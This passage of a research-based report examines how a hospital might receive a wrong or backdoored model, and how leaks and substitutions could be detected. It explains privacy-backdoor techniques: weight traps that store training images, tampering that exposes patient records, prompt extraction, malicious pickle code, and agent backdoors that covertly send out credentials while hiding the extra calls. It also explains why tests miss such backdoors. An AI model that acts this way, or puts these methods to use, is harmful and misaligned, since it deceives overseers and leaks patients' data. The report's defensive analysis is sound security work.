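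A mismatch doesn't always protect the user. Hu and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know the finished agent's conversation format, and none of the poisoned documents contained it. Documents that stated the connection between trigger and command in ordinary prose still produced a working backdoor, usually a much stronger one than sample conversations did. The paths in the test requests were also new to the model. A language model may therefore apply a general rule in a system that its attacker never saw.

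Retraining the model for a new task makes a targeted attack especially difficult. Gao and colleagues explain that an attacker who doesn't know the new labels can't make the trigger produce a chosen one. An untargeted attack needs only a wrong answer, which is why the Swedish network could still misread signs in categories that the American network it was retrained from had never had.

#### The near-copy

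All these obstacles disappear if the wrong model is almost the same as the right one. It does the same task with the same labels and image preparation, so it works with the hospital's software. Its answers look normal, so nobody has a reason to inspect it.

An attacker can alter a published model and redistribute the near-copy. Gao and colleagues describe a method that doesn't need the original training data. The attacker instead reconstructs substitute data from the model and then retrains only some of its layers.

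The backdoored model can also be one of the hospital's own old checkpoints. Suppose somebody poisoned the X-rays used to train last year's classifier so that it would label any X-ray with a white square "healthy". The hospital discovers this, cleans its data and trains a new classifier, but keeps the old checkpoints in storage. Months later, an engineer at the provider restores one of them by mistake. The attacker designed the backdoor for this hospital and its software and already knows the trigger, but may have assumed that the attack had failed until it starts working again.

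Most near-copies are harmless, but the earlier four-part calculation shows how much a few bad ones could matter. The illustrative chance that an engineer picks up the wrong file is still 1 in 1,000. If 1 in 20 of the files they might pick by mistake comes from the poisoned run, nobody notices in time, and the attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of getting a marked X-ray into the queue, the chance of an attack is 1 in 200,000. That is about the same as for the name an attacker had registered in advance, and 10,000 times higher than for a random error.

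## How could the backdoored model leak confidential data?

ENISA lists confidentiality among the properties at risk but doesn't explain how the replacement model would leak confidential data. Neighbouring entries suggest some possibilities. "Model backdoors" mentions backdoors that expose a model's inner workings, "Elevation-of-Privilege" includes finding out whether particular data was in the training set, and "Unauthorized access to models' code" covers malicious code that accesses users' datasets.

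Confidential data could leak through the hospital's classifier even though it only outputs "pneumonia" or "healthy", because its weights come from thousands of patients' X-rays and the machine that runs it may hold passwords. What can leak depends largely on when the swap happens. If an engineer swaps the finished classifier for the wrong model, that model wasn't trained on the hospital's X-rays and can't reveal them. If the training job instead starts from the wrong base weights, or resumes from another run's checkpoint, the wrong model is trained on the X-rays, and an attacker may have prepared it to retain them.

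| Leak | When the swap has to happen | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples stored in the weights | Before training ends | The trained weights |
| Confirmation that a person's record was used | Before training ends | The record, and queries that return scores |
| Training prompts repeated on request | Before training ends | A large number of queries |
| Code in the model file | Before any machine loads the file | A network connection out of that machine |
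| Disclosure by an agent | Before or during deployment | A trigger, and a connection out or access to the answers |
| Another customer's model | At delivery or deployment | The weights or queries, but no backdoor |

In the first five rows, the swap installs a prepared model but doesn't give the attacker the access listed in the last column. In the last row, the swap itself gives the model to somebody who shouldn't have it.

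### Training examples stored in the weights

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered the weights of ready-made models so that later training would copy individual examples into them. They call the altered parts data traps. The simplest trap is a single unit of the network, which computes

h = max(0, w · x + b)

Here x is an image, written as a list of pixel values, and the attacker has set the weights w and b so that very few images make h positive. When an image x̂ does so, training adjusts the unit:

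change in w = −ηg x̂

change in b = −ηg

Here η is the size of the training step, and g measures how strongly h affects the loss. Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x̂, the whole image. The attacker chose the starting values of w and b, so they need only the final values to work out the changes.

Training continues for thousands of steps after that, and further images would blur the stored one. The trap therefore has to close after a single use. For any later image x, the sum inside the unit becomes

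w · x + b − ηg(x̂ · x + 1)

Feng and Tramèr scale the pixel values to between 0 and 1, so the bracketed term is always positive. If g is positive and large enough, the sum is below zero for every later image, so h stays at zero and training no longer changes the unit.

To get the right g, the attacker needs the network to misclassify the captured image. A very large weight between the trap and the output makes the network's prediction almost random whenever the trap opens. If the victim has given the model a new, randomly set last layer with 101 classes, the prediction will be wrong about 99 per cent of the time. With the hospital's two labels, it would be wrong only half the time, so the trap would fail to close more often, which usually leaves it holding an unreadable mixture.

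An attacker who also controls the last layer can avoid most of these failures. Feng and Tramèr point out that this is possible when the victim starts from a finished classifier, and they give medical imaging as one example. If the hospital's job accidentally resumes from another X-ray run's checkpoint, it inherits that run's last layer too.

#### What the traps recovered

The first test used a small network with 64 traps, trained on 10,000 small photographs. Most of the recovered pictures were indistinguishable from the originals. Feng and Tramèr then built traps into two larger transformers, the design most big models now use. They fine-tuned an image model, ViT-B/32, on photographs in 101 categories, and a language model, BERT, to sort questions by type.

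They recovered dozens of examples. The photographs were in greyscale with uneven brightness, but were recognisable. Many of the questions were recovered word for word, sometimes with a few stray words at the end. One question, from a version of BERT that was easier to trap, was "what causes pneumonia?"

The traps lowered the image model's accuracy on test photographs to 82.6 per cent, compared with 95.0 per cent for the original model after the same kind of training. Some of this loss came from clearing space for the traps. The researchers suggest that an attacker could compensate by starting from a bigger model, but a hospital that knew what accuracy to expect might well reject this model. Traps that failed to close could also ruin a transformer's training, and the published results come from runs in which this didn't happen.

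#### Who can read them?

An attacker generally needs the trained weights to read the traps. With queries alone, Feng and Tramèr recovered an image only from the small network. They needed fewer than 10,000 queries, but had to feed in arbitrary numbers that no X-ray machine would produce.

A mistaken substitution doesn't give an outsider the weights. An insider at the provider may have them, but someone who can open the hospital's training folder can probably open the X-rays too. The traps are more useful to someone who gets the weights later, for example if the hospital publishes its classifier, believing it contains no patient data. The Vertex AI flaw that Hadad found would also have given an attacker the weights, by delivering a copy of the customer's model.

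Feng and Tramèr assumed that the victim retrains all the weights, but many people use LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes a data-storing backdoor that still works when the victim applies LoRA to the main blocks of a language model, although the layer that stores the data needs ordinary training. *MineGrad* (2026) recovers training data by tampering with both the base model and the LoRA weights. However, the first attack targets federated training, in which several parties send updates to a shared model, and the second reconstructs the data from the adjustments made during training. An attacker who sees only the hospital's finished classifier has less information to use.

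### Was this person's record used?

An attacker may only want to know whether a particular record was in the training data. Finding this out is called membership inference. If the hospital trained its classifier only on X-rays of patients with suspected pneumonia, confirming that someone's X-ray was in the training data reveals that they had suspected pneumonia.

Models tend to have a lower loss on records they trained on, so an attacker can compare scores. In another paper with the main title *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) tampered with base models to widen the difference. Their attacker chooses a set of target records and trains the base model to minimise

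α · mean loss on ordinary data − (1 − α) · mean loss on the targets

The minus sign makes the model unusually bad at the targets, while the first term keeps it good at everything else. When the victim fine-tunes the model, the loss falls sharply for targets in the victim's data and stays higher for the rest. This worked well for image models. For language models, Wen and colleagues instead made the base model memorise all the targets. Fine-tuning then reinforced its memory of the targets in the victim's data and weakened its memory of the others.

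The table gives the share of training records that the attack correctly identified when it was allowed to mislabel 1 per cent of other records as training records.

| Fine-tuning data | Clean base model | Tampered base model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| General text with personal details added | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| MIMIC-IV (medical notes) with patient records added | 2.4% | 93.3% |

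Suppose an attacker has the records of 1,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data. At the rates in the last row, with a clean base model the attacker would pick out about two of the 100, along with nine people who weren't in the training data, so most of the identifications would be wrong. With the backdoored base model, the attacker would correctly pick out 93 people and again wrongly pick out nine.

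The medical result needs some caution because the target records were artificial. Wen and colleagues invented 150 patients, gave each a rare disease, and tested for 75 of them. A patient with a common illness would presumably stand out less.

The victim would have trouble noticing the tampering, since the fine-tuned model's accuracy on ImageNet was 74.8 per cent with the tampered base and 75.0 per cent with the clean one. LoRA reduced the leak, but in the test with personal details the attack still found 32.6 per cent of the records, against 2.0 per cent with a clean base.

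This attack needs only a service that returns scores with its answers, not access to the weights. It still found 44.8 per cent of the records when the scores were restricted to the five most likely words. A hospital that returns only a diagnosis, without scores, would give the attacker less to compare.

The attack is awkward to combine with an accident because its targets must be chosen in advance. If a model prepared to expose one clinic's patients ended up at the hospital by mistake, the targets would be the wrong people. The hospital's patients might still be exposed, though, since Wen and colleagues found that the tampering also exposed similar records they hadn't targeted, at a rate of about 66 per cent. An ordinary backdoor, such as the white square, is much less useful for this purpose. *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?* (2023) reports that backdoors affected membership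 inference less than other kinds of poisoning did.

Differential privacy is the standard protection against such leaks. It limits how much any one training example can change the weights and adds random noise, which sets a mathematical cap on what the model can reveal. Engineers often choose a high cap because they expect the real leak to be far smaller. But when Feng and Tramèr built a base model to expose one chosen record, the estimated leak reached 64 to 73 per cent of the cap. A hospital that starts from untrusted weights, knowingly or not, should therefore choose a cap on the assumption that the leak could reach it.

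### Training prompts repeated on request

Suppose the hospital also fine-tunes a language model to answer staff questions, using 5,000 past questions and answers. Many of the questions describe patients. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2025) showed that whoever prepared the base model could later get the fine-tuned model to repeat questions from its fine-tuning data.

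The attacker trains the base model to follow a special instruction, which asks for a prompt from its training data that begins with a given word. During this training, the correct reply is a prompt from the attacker's own data, or a statement that no prompt begins with that word. The attacker then releases the model. When the hospital fine-tunes it, the instruction starts to produce the hospital's questions instead, because the model has learned to link the instruction to whatever prompts it was trained on.

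Zhang and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 32 billion weights, fine-tuned on sets of 5,000 examples. They first assumed the attacker knew nothing about the victim's data and had to guess the opening words from public collections. In the best case, the attack recovered 76.3 per cent of the prompts exactly. Guessing the words was easy, since the 50 most common began 88.5 per cent of the prompts in one set and 96.4 per cent in the other. An attacker who knew every opening word, and how many prompts began with each, could recover up to 94.9 per cent.

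The attack uses only ordinary queries, but it needs a great many. The experiments used 2,000 answers for each opening word, so 50 words would require 100,000 queries. The 94.9 per cent result took about a million queries. An attacker who sent that many to the hospital's staff assistant would be easy to detect if anyone monitored the number of queries.

The leak also depends on the model being trained to predict the prompts as well as the answers, which encourages it to memorise the prompts. Zhang and colleagues say the attack relies mainly on this training method. Several training packages, including a popular one from Hugging Face, used it by default. Training on the answers alone is therefore an obvious precaution.

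#### The defences

Zhang and colleagues tried three other defences, with discouraging results:

- **Asking the model for its training prompts.** A defender who doesn't know the exact instruction can try something similar. On one backdoored model this recovered 26.7 per cent of the prompts, compared with 4.6 per cent on a clean one, which would have given the backdoor away. But when the attacker used a nonsense phrase as the instruction, the defender's version recovered only 6.2 per cent, while the attacker's still recovered 35.9 per cent.
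- **Training for longer.** This generally made the leak worse, because the model learned the prompts better.
- **Differential privacy.** It almost eliminated the leak, but accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 14.0 per cent to between 1.2 and 4.6 per cent.

An accidental replacement can put the backdoored base model into use, but the attacker still has to find out who is using it. Developers often announce which base model they used, but after an accident the hospital would name the model it had meant to use, which would mislead the attacker too. Some developers don't name their base model at all, so Zhang and colleagues describe a second backdoor that identifies the model when queried. An attacker could use it to check any chatbot they could reach, but not an assistant on the hospital's internal network.

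### Code in the model file

If the wrong model is stored as a pickle file, commands in the file can steal credentials as soon as a program loads it, as they did in Hadad's demonstration. An attacker with the hospital's credentials might be able to open the storage that holds the X-rays. If the commands run on the training machine, they may be able to copy the X-rays directly, which would make data traps unnecessary.

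Malicious code in a model's files is separate from a backdoor in the weights, and it can do anything the loading program has permission to do. The Safetensors format keeps such code out of the weights file but, as Wen and colleagues note, doesn't protect against backdoors in the weights. A hospital that uses Safetensors should also block the loader from running programs that come with a model.

Hugging Face chose to keep allowing pickle files alongside the safer format, and Ali and Case were still finding malicious models on the site in 2026.

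Of the leaks that involve an attacker, this one fits an accidental replacement best, because the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the hospital in advance. The stolen credentials arrive with an indication of where they came from. The code still needs a way to send them. Limiting the machine's connections to a short list of approved addresses would block most such attempts, but training jobs often have wider access so that they can download models and software.

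### Agents that send data out

A backdoor in an agent's weights can leak confidential data through the agent's tool calls. A classifier makes no tool calls, so a backdoor in its weights can't send anything out. The hospital would therefore be at risk if it had an assistant that could read patient files and search the web.

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built a backdoor that leaks user data. It responds to the meaning of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Once triggered, the agent uses its memory tool to fetch what it has stored about the user, then sends this out in a seemingly ordinary request for information. The attacker controls the reply and can use it to steer the conversation so that the user reveals more with each turn.

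According to the summary in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), an agent with another recent backdoor, SilentCall, behaves correctly until the computer's clock reaches a chosen year. After that, whenever it makes a legitimate tool call, it makes a second one that sends out credentials. The attack worked on at least 99.6 per cent of triggered requests. The visible answers never mentioned the extra call, and standard tests of the model's behaviour didn't reveal the backdoor.

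Like the year trigger in *Sleeper Agents*, this trigger doesn't need anyone to deliver it. The outgoing call can also show the attacker where the model has ended up. But the agent needs suitable tools. If the backdoor calls a tool that the hospital's software doesn't have, the call will presumably fail and may leave an error in the logs.

SilentCall is also easier to detect than one would expect from its success rate. *Model-as-a-Trojan* lists three methods that exposed it: monitoring tool calls as they happen, sampling answers with more randomness than usual, and examining the distribution of the model's weights. Monitoring is the most practical for a hospital, because the software that carries out the calls can record each one and refuse unfamiliar addresses.

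Blocking the network doesn't protect data that the assistant can put in its answers. If the hospital opened the assistant to the public and let it read appointment records, an attacker with only query access could type the trigger and ask for the records.

### Receiving another customer's model

The wrong model may belong to another customer of the same provider, in which case delivering it is a leak even if nobody has tampered with anything. Suppose a clinic has fine-tuned a language model on messages from its patients, and an engineer delivers it to the hospital by mistake. The hospital now has the clinic's weights, or can at least query the model, and everyone who uses the hospital's service may be able to query it too.

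A clean model can reveal a fair amount of its training data. When Zhang and colleagues tried their extraction instruction on a model with 7 billion weights and no backdoor, they recovered 9.1 per cent of its 5,000 training prompts, or about 455, compared with 39.6 per cent from the backdoored version. Membership inference also works on clean models, as the ImageNet figure of 18.8 per cent shows. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) describes how to strengthen it by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model. If the clinic started from a public model, the recipient can download that model and make the comparison.

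An honest hospital would have no reason to attempt these attacks, but it could learn other information without them. The files that come with a classifier often list its labels, which could reveal that a company is developing a test for a particular disease. The weights themselves may also be a trade secret, especially if the clinic spent a lot of money on training.

The same mistake can also expose the hospital's data. If the engineer mixed up two deliveries, the clinic now has a classifier trained on X-rays of the hospital's patients. The classifier would leak much less than a language model because it can't output an X-ray, but the clinic could still test whether a particular X-ray was in the training data.

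ENISA's closest entry to this case is "Misconfiguration or mishandling of AI system", which lists confidentiality as the only property at risk. If the replacement is a random error, the most likely leak is that a customer receives another customer's model, because many of the files an engineer might pick up on a shared system belong to someone else and few have a backdoor.

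## Would ordinary testing reveal the substitution?

Ordinary testing may well show that the hospital has the wrong model, but it is unlikely to show that the model has a backdoor. Two models usually differ a little on ordinary inputs, so a tester who knows how the right model answers can look for differences. A backdoor changes the model's answers only on inputs that contain the trigger, which the tester doesn't know.

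The hospital could find out whether it has the right model without knowing whether that model has a backdoor. It could confirm that it has exactly the model it trained, even though that model learned a backdoor from poisoned X-rays. It could also discover that it has the wrong model and delete it without ever learning whether it was dangerous.

### Why accuracy tests miss backdoors

A hospital would normally check a new classifier by measuring its accuracy on X-rays that played no part in training. Suppose that one X-ray in a million happens to contain the trigger. The chance that 10,000 randomly chosen test X-rays include at least one of these is

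1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995

or about 1 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance, the hospital would need about 3 million test X-rays.

Even if a test image contained the trigger, somebody would have to notice the error. A classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time makes about 500 mistakes on 10,000 X-rays, and the one caused by the trigger would look like any other. The trigger may also be rarer than one in a million, because an attacker can choose one that never occurs naturally. The BadNets digit experiments used such a trigger, so no number of ordinary test images would have activated it.

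Accuracy is also a poor way to tell two clean models apart. If a classifier's true accuracy is 95 per cent, its score on 1,000 test X-rays will typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points by chance, so a wrong model that is half a point worse could easily pass.

### Comparing answers one by one

A more sensitive test is to store the intended model's answers to a fixed set of X-rays and later give the same X-rays to the model in service. Suppose two classifiers each get 950 out of 1,000 X-rays right, but only half of their mistakes are on the same X-rays. They have the same accuracy but disagree on 50 X-rays. The same weights should give almost exactly the same answers, so even a few disagreements would need an explanation. Comparing confidence scores is more sensitive still, because two models that both answer "pneumonia" will rarely be equally confident. The hospital only has to allow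 for tiny numerical differences between processors.

Comparing a model's answers with stored ones can reveal a substitution only if the stored answers came from the right model. If an engineer swaps the finished file by mistake, a comparison with answers recorded at the end of training will reveal the mistake. But if the training job resumed from another run's checkpoint, the recorded answers also came from the wrong model, so the answers will match.

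Language models are harder to compare because they usually choose each token partly at random. Making them always choose the most likely token doesn't solve the problem. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this with two open models, putting 100 questions to copies on several hosting services and to their own local copies. No hosted answer exactly matched the local one, which they attribute to small numerical differences between processors and to differences in the providers' software.

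### Statistical tests on samples of text

An auditor can instead collect many answers and ask whether they could plausibly have come from the right model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from a hosted service with answers from a trusted copy. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, let k(y, y′) be the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then estimates

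mean k within the service's answers + mean k within the trusted answers − 2 × mean k between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, answers should be as similar between the sets as within them, so the result should be close to zero. To find out how large a result could arise by chance, the auditor repeats the calculation many times with both sets drawn from the trusted copy.

The researchers tried this with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt. They looked for two changes that providers sometimes make: quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely, and watermarking, which puts a hidden statistical pattern in the text. The median chance of detection was 77.4 per cent.

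Complete swaps were easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test caught every swap, except between some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where it succeeded about 75 per cent of the time. It also detected brief fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning a model to add a backdoor may therefore change its ordinary answers enough for the test to detect, even if nobody finds the trigger.

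#### The audit of Llama services

In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. The outputs of its version of one small Llama model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test.

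These results don't prove that any company used the wrong model. Quantisation, a watermark or a badly implemented setting could also cause a deviation. Perplexity's answers, for example, appeared less varied than those from the original weights, which could be due to a different randomness setting. An auditor who finds a deviation has good reason to question the provider, but can't tell from the test alone what caused it.

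#### Where output tests fail

Cai and colleagues tried several ways of detecting quantised models from their outputs, with poor results. Programs trained to distinguish a quantised model's text from the original's did no better than chance. Benchmark scores were hardly more useful, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on a test of general knowledge and a quantised version scored 77.8 per cent. When asked what it was, a model revealed its family at best, and the provider could use a hidden instruction to make it give another model's name.

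They also tried the test from *Model Equality Testing*. When only 20 per cent of the answers came from a quantised model, it detected the change about as often as it raises false alarms. With smaller models it did badly even when all the answers came from the quantised version, a much weaker result than in the original paper.

Some of these failures matter less when the substitution is accidental. Cai and colleagues worry about a dishonest provider that recognises an auditor's questions and sends only those to the right model. A provider that made an honest mistake has no reason to do this. But an accident can still misroute only some requests, as happened in Anthropic's routing error.

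The strongest evidence from outside a service is the probability the model gives each token, which plays the same role as the hospital classifier's scores. Even quantisation changes these probabilities noticeably. However, the probabilities vary slightly with hardware and software, and some services, including Amazon's Bedrock and Anthropic's, did not provide them as of March 2025.

#### Newer audits

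Honest services can run the same model in different ways, with different levels of randomness, penalties for repetition or hidden instructions. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test to allow for this. They use a trusted copy of the model to calculate how surprising each answer is:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens add more surprise. Changing a setting tends to shift z for all the answers together. The auditor therefore adjusts the randomness setting in the calculation until the average z is close to zero, then counts the answers with z above 3. The service fails the test if that count is higher than a range of legitimate settings would normally produce.

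The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent across 26 endpoints that served the model they advertised. The table shows how often the test detected a substitution when 10 per cent of 200 requests went to a model other than the advertised Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
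| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, hosted by an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, hosted by its developer | 42% | 0% |

The previous release was the hardest to detect, which is a problem for the hospital because an engineer could easily pick up an old version by mistake. The researchers didn't test a complete swap, which should be easier to detect than a 10 per cent one. They created the mixtures themselves from real answers, and they work for the company that developed the test.

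The researchers adapted two older tests, including the one from *Model Equality Testing*, to accept the same range of settings, but neither ever detected the 10 per cent substitution of the previous release. The new test still has trouble with hidden instructions. One endpoint whose provider says it adds its own instructions failed 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones. An auditor who didn't know about the instructions could have accused the provider of using a different model.

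*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes how to choose the test question that needs the fewest queries, with separate procedures for complete and partial substitution. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) covers "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one of them, answers from supposed copies of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed statistically from the official models' answers on two benchmarks. According to the paper, passing such a test doesn't certify a service, because the result applies only to the samples tested.

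All these comparisons need a trusted source of answers. Anyone can download a public model, but if the hospital fine-tuned its assistant in the provider's cloud, the provider may have the only copy. The hospital can compare the assistant's answers with earlier ones, but this will only reveal a swap made after the hospital collected its first sample.

### Searching an image classifier for triggers

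If the hospital has the weights, it can look for a trigger directly. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) credits Neural Cleanse (2019) as the first method for reconstructing triggers. Neural Cleanse's creators reasoned that a backdoor acts as a shortcut to the attacker's label, so a small patch should push any image into that class, while reaching other labels should take a larger change.

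For each label, the program searches for the smallest patch that works, much as Tao and colleagues later did, and then checks whether any patch is unusually small. If s is the size of one patch and m is the median size, the patch's anomaly index is

|s − m| / (1.48 × median distance from m)

A patch well below the median size with an index above 2 suggests a backdoor. Suppose the patches for five labels cover 105, 100, 98, 95 and 20 pixels. The median is 98 and the median distance from it is 3, so the 20-pixel patch has an index of about 18.

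In this form, the method can't work on the hospital's classifier, which has only two labels. With two patches, the median lies halfway between their sizes, so both are equally far from it. The index is therefore always 1/1.48, or about 0.7, however small one patch is. A later scanner, which Gao and colleagues describe in their 2020 review of backdoors, might suit the hospital better. It looks for a patch that makes the model give similar outputs for all images, whatever the label.

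With more labels, Neural Cleanse can still raise false alarms or miss real backdoors. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse can find a small, almost perfectly effective patch for an unpoisoned class, as one would expect if normally trained models have backdoors that nobody planted. In one case, the reconstructed "trigger" for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane. According to *SoK* (2023), a comparison of trigger types, attackers can easily evade the method by using several triggers, a large trigger, or a target label that depends on the input.

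A backdoor can also stay dormant until someone converts the model. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes models that passed Neural Cleanse at full precision but contained working backdoors after quantisation. In some cases Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor even after quantisation. The hospital should therefore test the file it will deploy, not just the one that came out of training.

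### Searching a language model for triggers

A language model has no short list of labels to check, and its trigger could be almost any text. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that gets around this by making the model reveal its own poisoning data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner works in three steps:

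1. It prompts the model with markers from its chat format, which can make it output fragments of memorised text.
2. It looks for pieces of text that stand out in this output and could be triggers.
3. It puts each candidate into a prompt and looks for two signs of a backdoor: the model focuses on the candidate almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random.

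The scanner doesn't have to find the whole trigger. Microsoft reports that part of a trigger often activates the backdoor, and in some models a single token is enough. Partial triggers were less reliable at activating the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 per cent) poisoned with backdoors that produce a fixed output, with no false alarms among 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, though, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves.

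The scanner did less well with six models that had a backdoor for writing insecure code, finding a working trigger in most but not all of them. Unlike, for example, a backdoor that repeats a set phrase, this kind doesn't produce a fixed output. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so a customer who can only send questions to a hosted model can't use it. Microsoft has tested it only on language models, so it doesn't help with the X-ray classifier.

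#### Triggers that depend on meaning

The scanner relies on the model having memorised the trigger as text, but a trigger can also be a topic or a situation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor activates when a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers let the model generate 512 short texts freely, and only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about a book title, which wouldn't have activated the backdoor. This tested the memorisation idea on one model, and the method may not have matched Microsoft's extraction step exactly.

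Knowing what the backdoor does makes its trigger easier to find, but the search can still fail. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the harmful behaviour and tried to work out which situations would cause it. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

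A trigger may also have two parts. Reese and colleagues describe backdoors that activate only when one phrase is in the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions) and another is in the user's message. A tester who tries only user messages would miss them, even if one contained the right phrase.

#### Inspecting internal activity

Researchers can also look for signs of a trigger in a model's internal calculations. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) planted triggers that made language models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights switch from English to French or German. They then broke down the models' internal activity into simpler patterns, called features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly.

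This could help a provider monitor a model in service, but the researchers already knew the triggers and could compare prompts with and without them. The hospital would have no such examples. Many of the features that best detected the trigger had little effect on the backdoor. Switching them off rarely stopped the change of language, so a feature that detects the trigger well doesn't necessarily show engineers what to repair.

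### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners can't fully solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect efficiently.

One construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature check to a finished model. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature on it. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise, it answers exactly as before. The attacker can use the key to create as many inputs that trigger the backdoor as they like, but a tester who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to trigger it.

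Someone with the model's files might still find the signature check. The paper's other construction prevents this too, but only for certain training methods that rely on randomly chosen features. The attacker tampers with the random choices and otherwise trains the model as instructed. No efficient test can then distinguish the result from a model trained without tampering, even with access to the weights and the training data.

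These proofs rule out a scanner that catches every possible backdoor. They don't show that the backdoors people plant are this well hidden, and the result about inspecting the weights doesn't cover every kind of neural network. The hospital can also still find out that it has the wrong file. If an attacker added a signature check to the hospital's own classifier, all the stored answers would still match, but the file's digest would change.

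#### Backdoors from poisoned labels

Kaneko (2026) showed in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker can't get this kind of protection just by poisoning the training labels. Training on the poisoned examples teaches the model a rule for recognising the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so any rule too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the attacker to teach the model.

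Kaneko tested this on four language models using sequences of 16 numbers. In one experiment, the secret rule was whether the number at a particular position was in the upper half of its range. The backdoored models recognised triggers with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 per cent. With a much harder rule based on cryptography, both sets of models were right only about half the time, no better than guessing.

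However, the defender needs examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, and a hospital that doesn't know whether its model has a backdoor won't have any. Kaneko also tried getting examples from an existing trigger search, which worked when the trigger required up to eight pieces of text to appear together but usually failed with ten. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, and other researchers have built cryptographic backdoors into language models that way.

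### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that provably do this for some problems. The methods draw on random self-reducibility, in which the answer to one question can be worked out from the answers to other, randomly chosen questions.

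A simple case shows how this works. Suppose the correct answers follow a rule f for which

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. The defender wants the answer for x but suspects that x contains a trigger. Instead of giving x to the model, the defender picks r at random, asks for the answers to x + r and r, and subtracts. In a suitable number system, each of these two inputs is completely random when considered alone, so the attacker can't arrange for either to contain the trigger. If the model is right on 99 per cent of random inputs, the result is right at least 98 per cent of the time. The defender can repeat this with new values of r and take the most common result.

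The defender doesn't need the weights for this approach, so it would work even on a hosted model with an undetectable backdoor. But it depends on the correct answers having a known mathematical structure. No known equation gives the diagnosis for one X-ray from the diagnoses for randomly altered versions of it, and the same is true of most questions people ask a language model.

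## How can anyone confirm that the right model is running?

A provider that has installed the wrong model by mistake isn't trying to hide it, so if the hospital asks which file the server loaded, an engineer's honest answer may reveal the error. A malicious provider could send the hospital the digest of the right file while serving a different one. Much of the research on verification assumes a malicious provider, so its methods are computationally demanding. A check that takes seconds, such as comparing digests, would catch many accidental replacements.

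Whoever made the backdoored model may have copied the name, description and size of a legitimate one, so the check can't rely on those. A digest check can also fail by accident. If an honest provider's script picks up the wrong classifier and then records that file's digest as the expected one, the two will match. The expected digest therefore has to come from an earlier step or a different person.

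### Fetching by digest

The hospital's script can request the file by its digest instead of by the name "xray-base". The software downloads the file, computes its digest and loads it only if the two digests match. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same digest. A stranger who took over an abandoned account name, as in Model Namespace Reuse, could upload a new model there, but it would fail this check.

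A matching digest proves that the file hasn't changed since somebody recorded the digest, but they may have recorded the digest of the wrong file. If the digest is on the same web page as the download, anyone who can replace the download can also replace the digest. A model consists of several files, so the hospital needs a digest for each, including the list of labels. The software also has to reject files that don't match their digests, or a mismatch can go unnoticed, as in the Caffe Model Zoo.

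Conversion also changes the digest, so someone has to compare the converted weights with the originals and then record a new digest.

### Signatures

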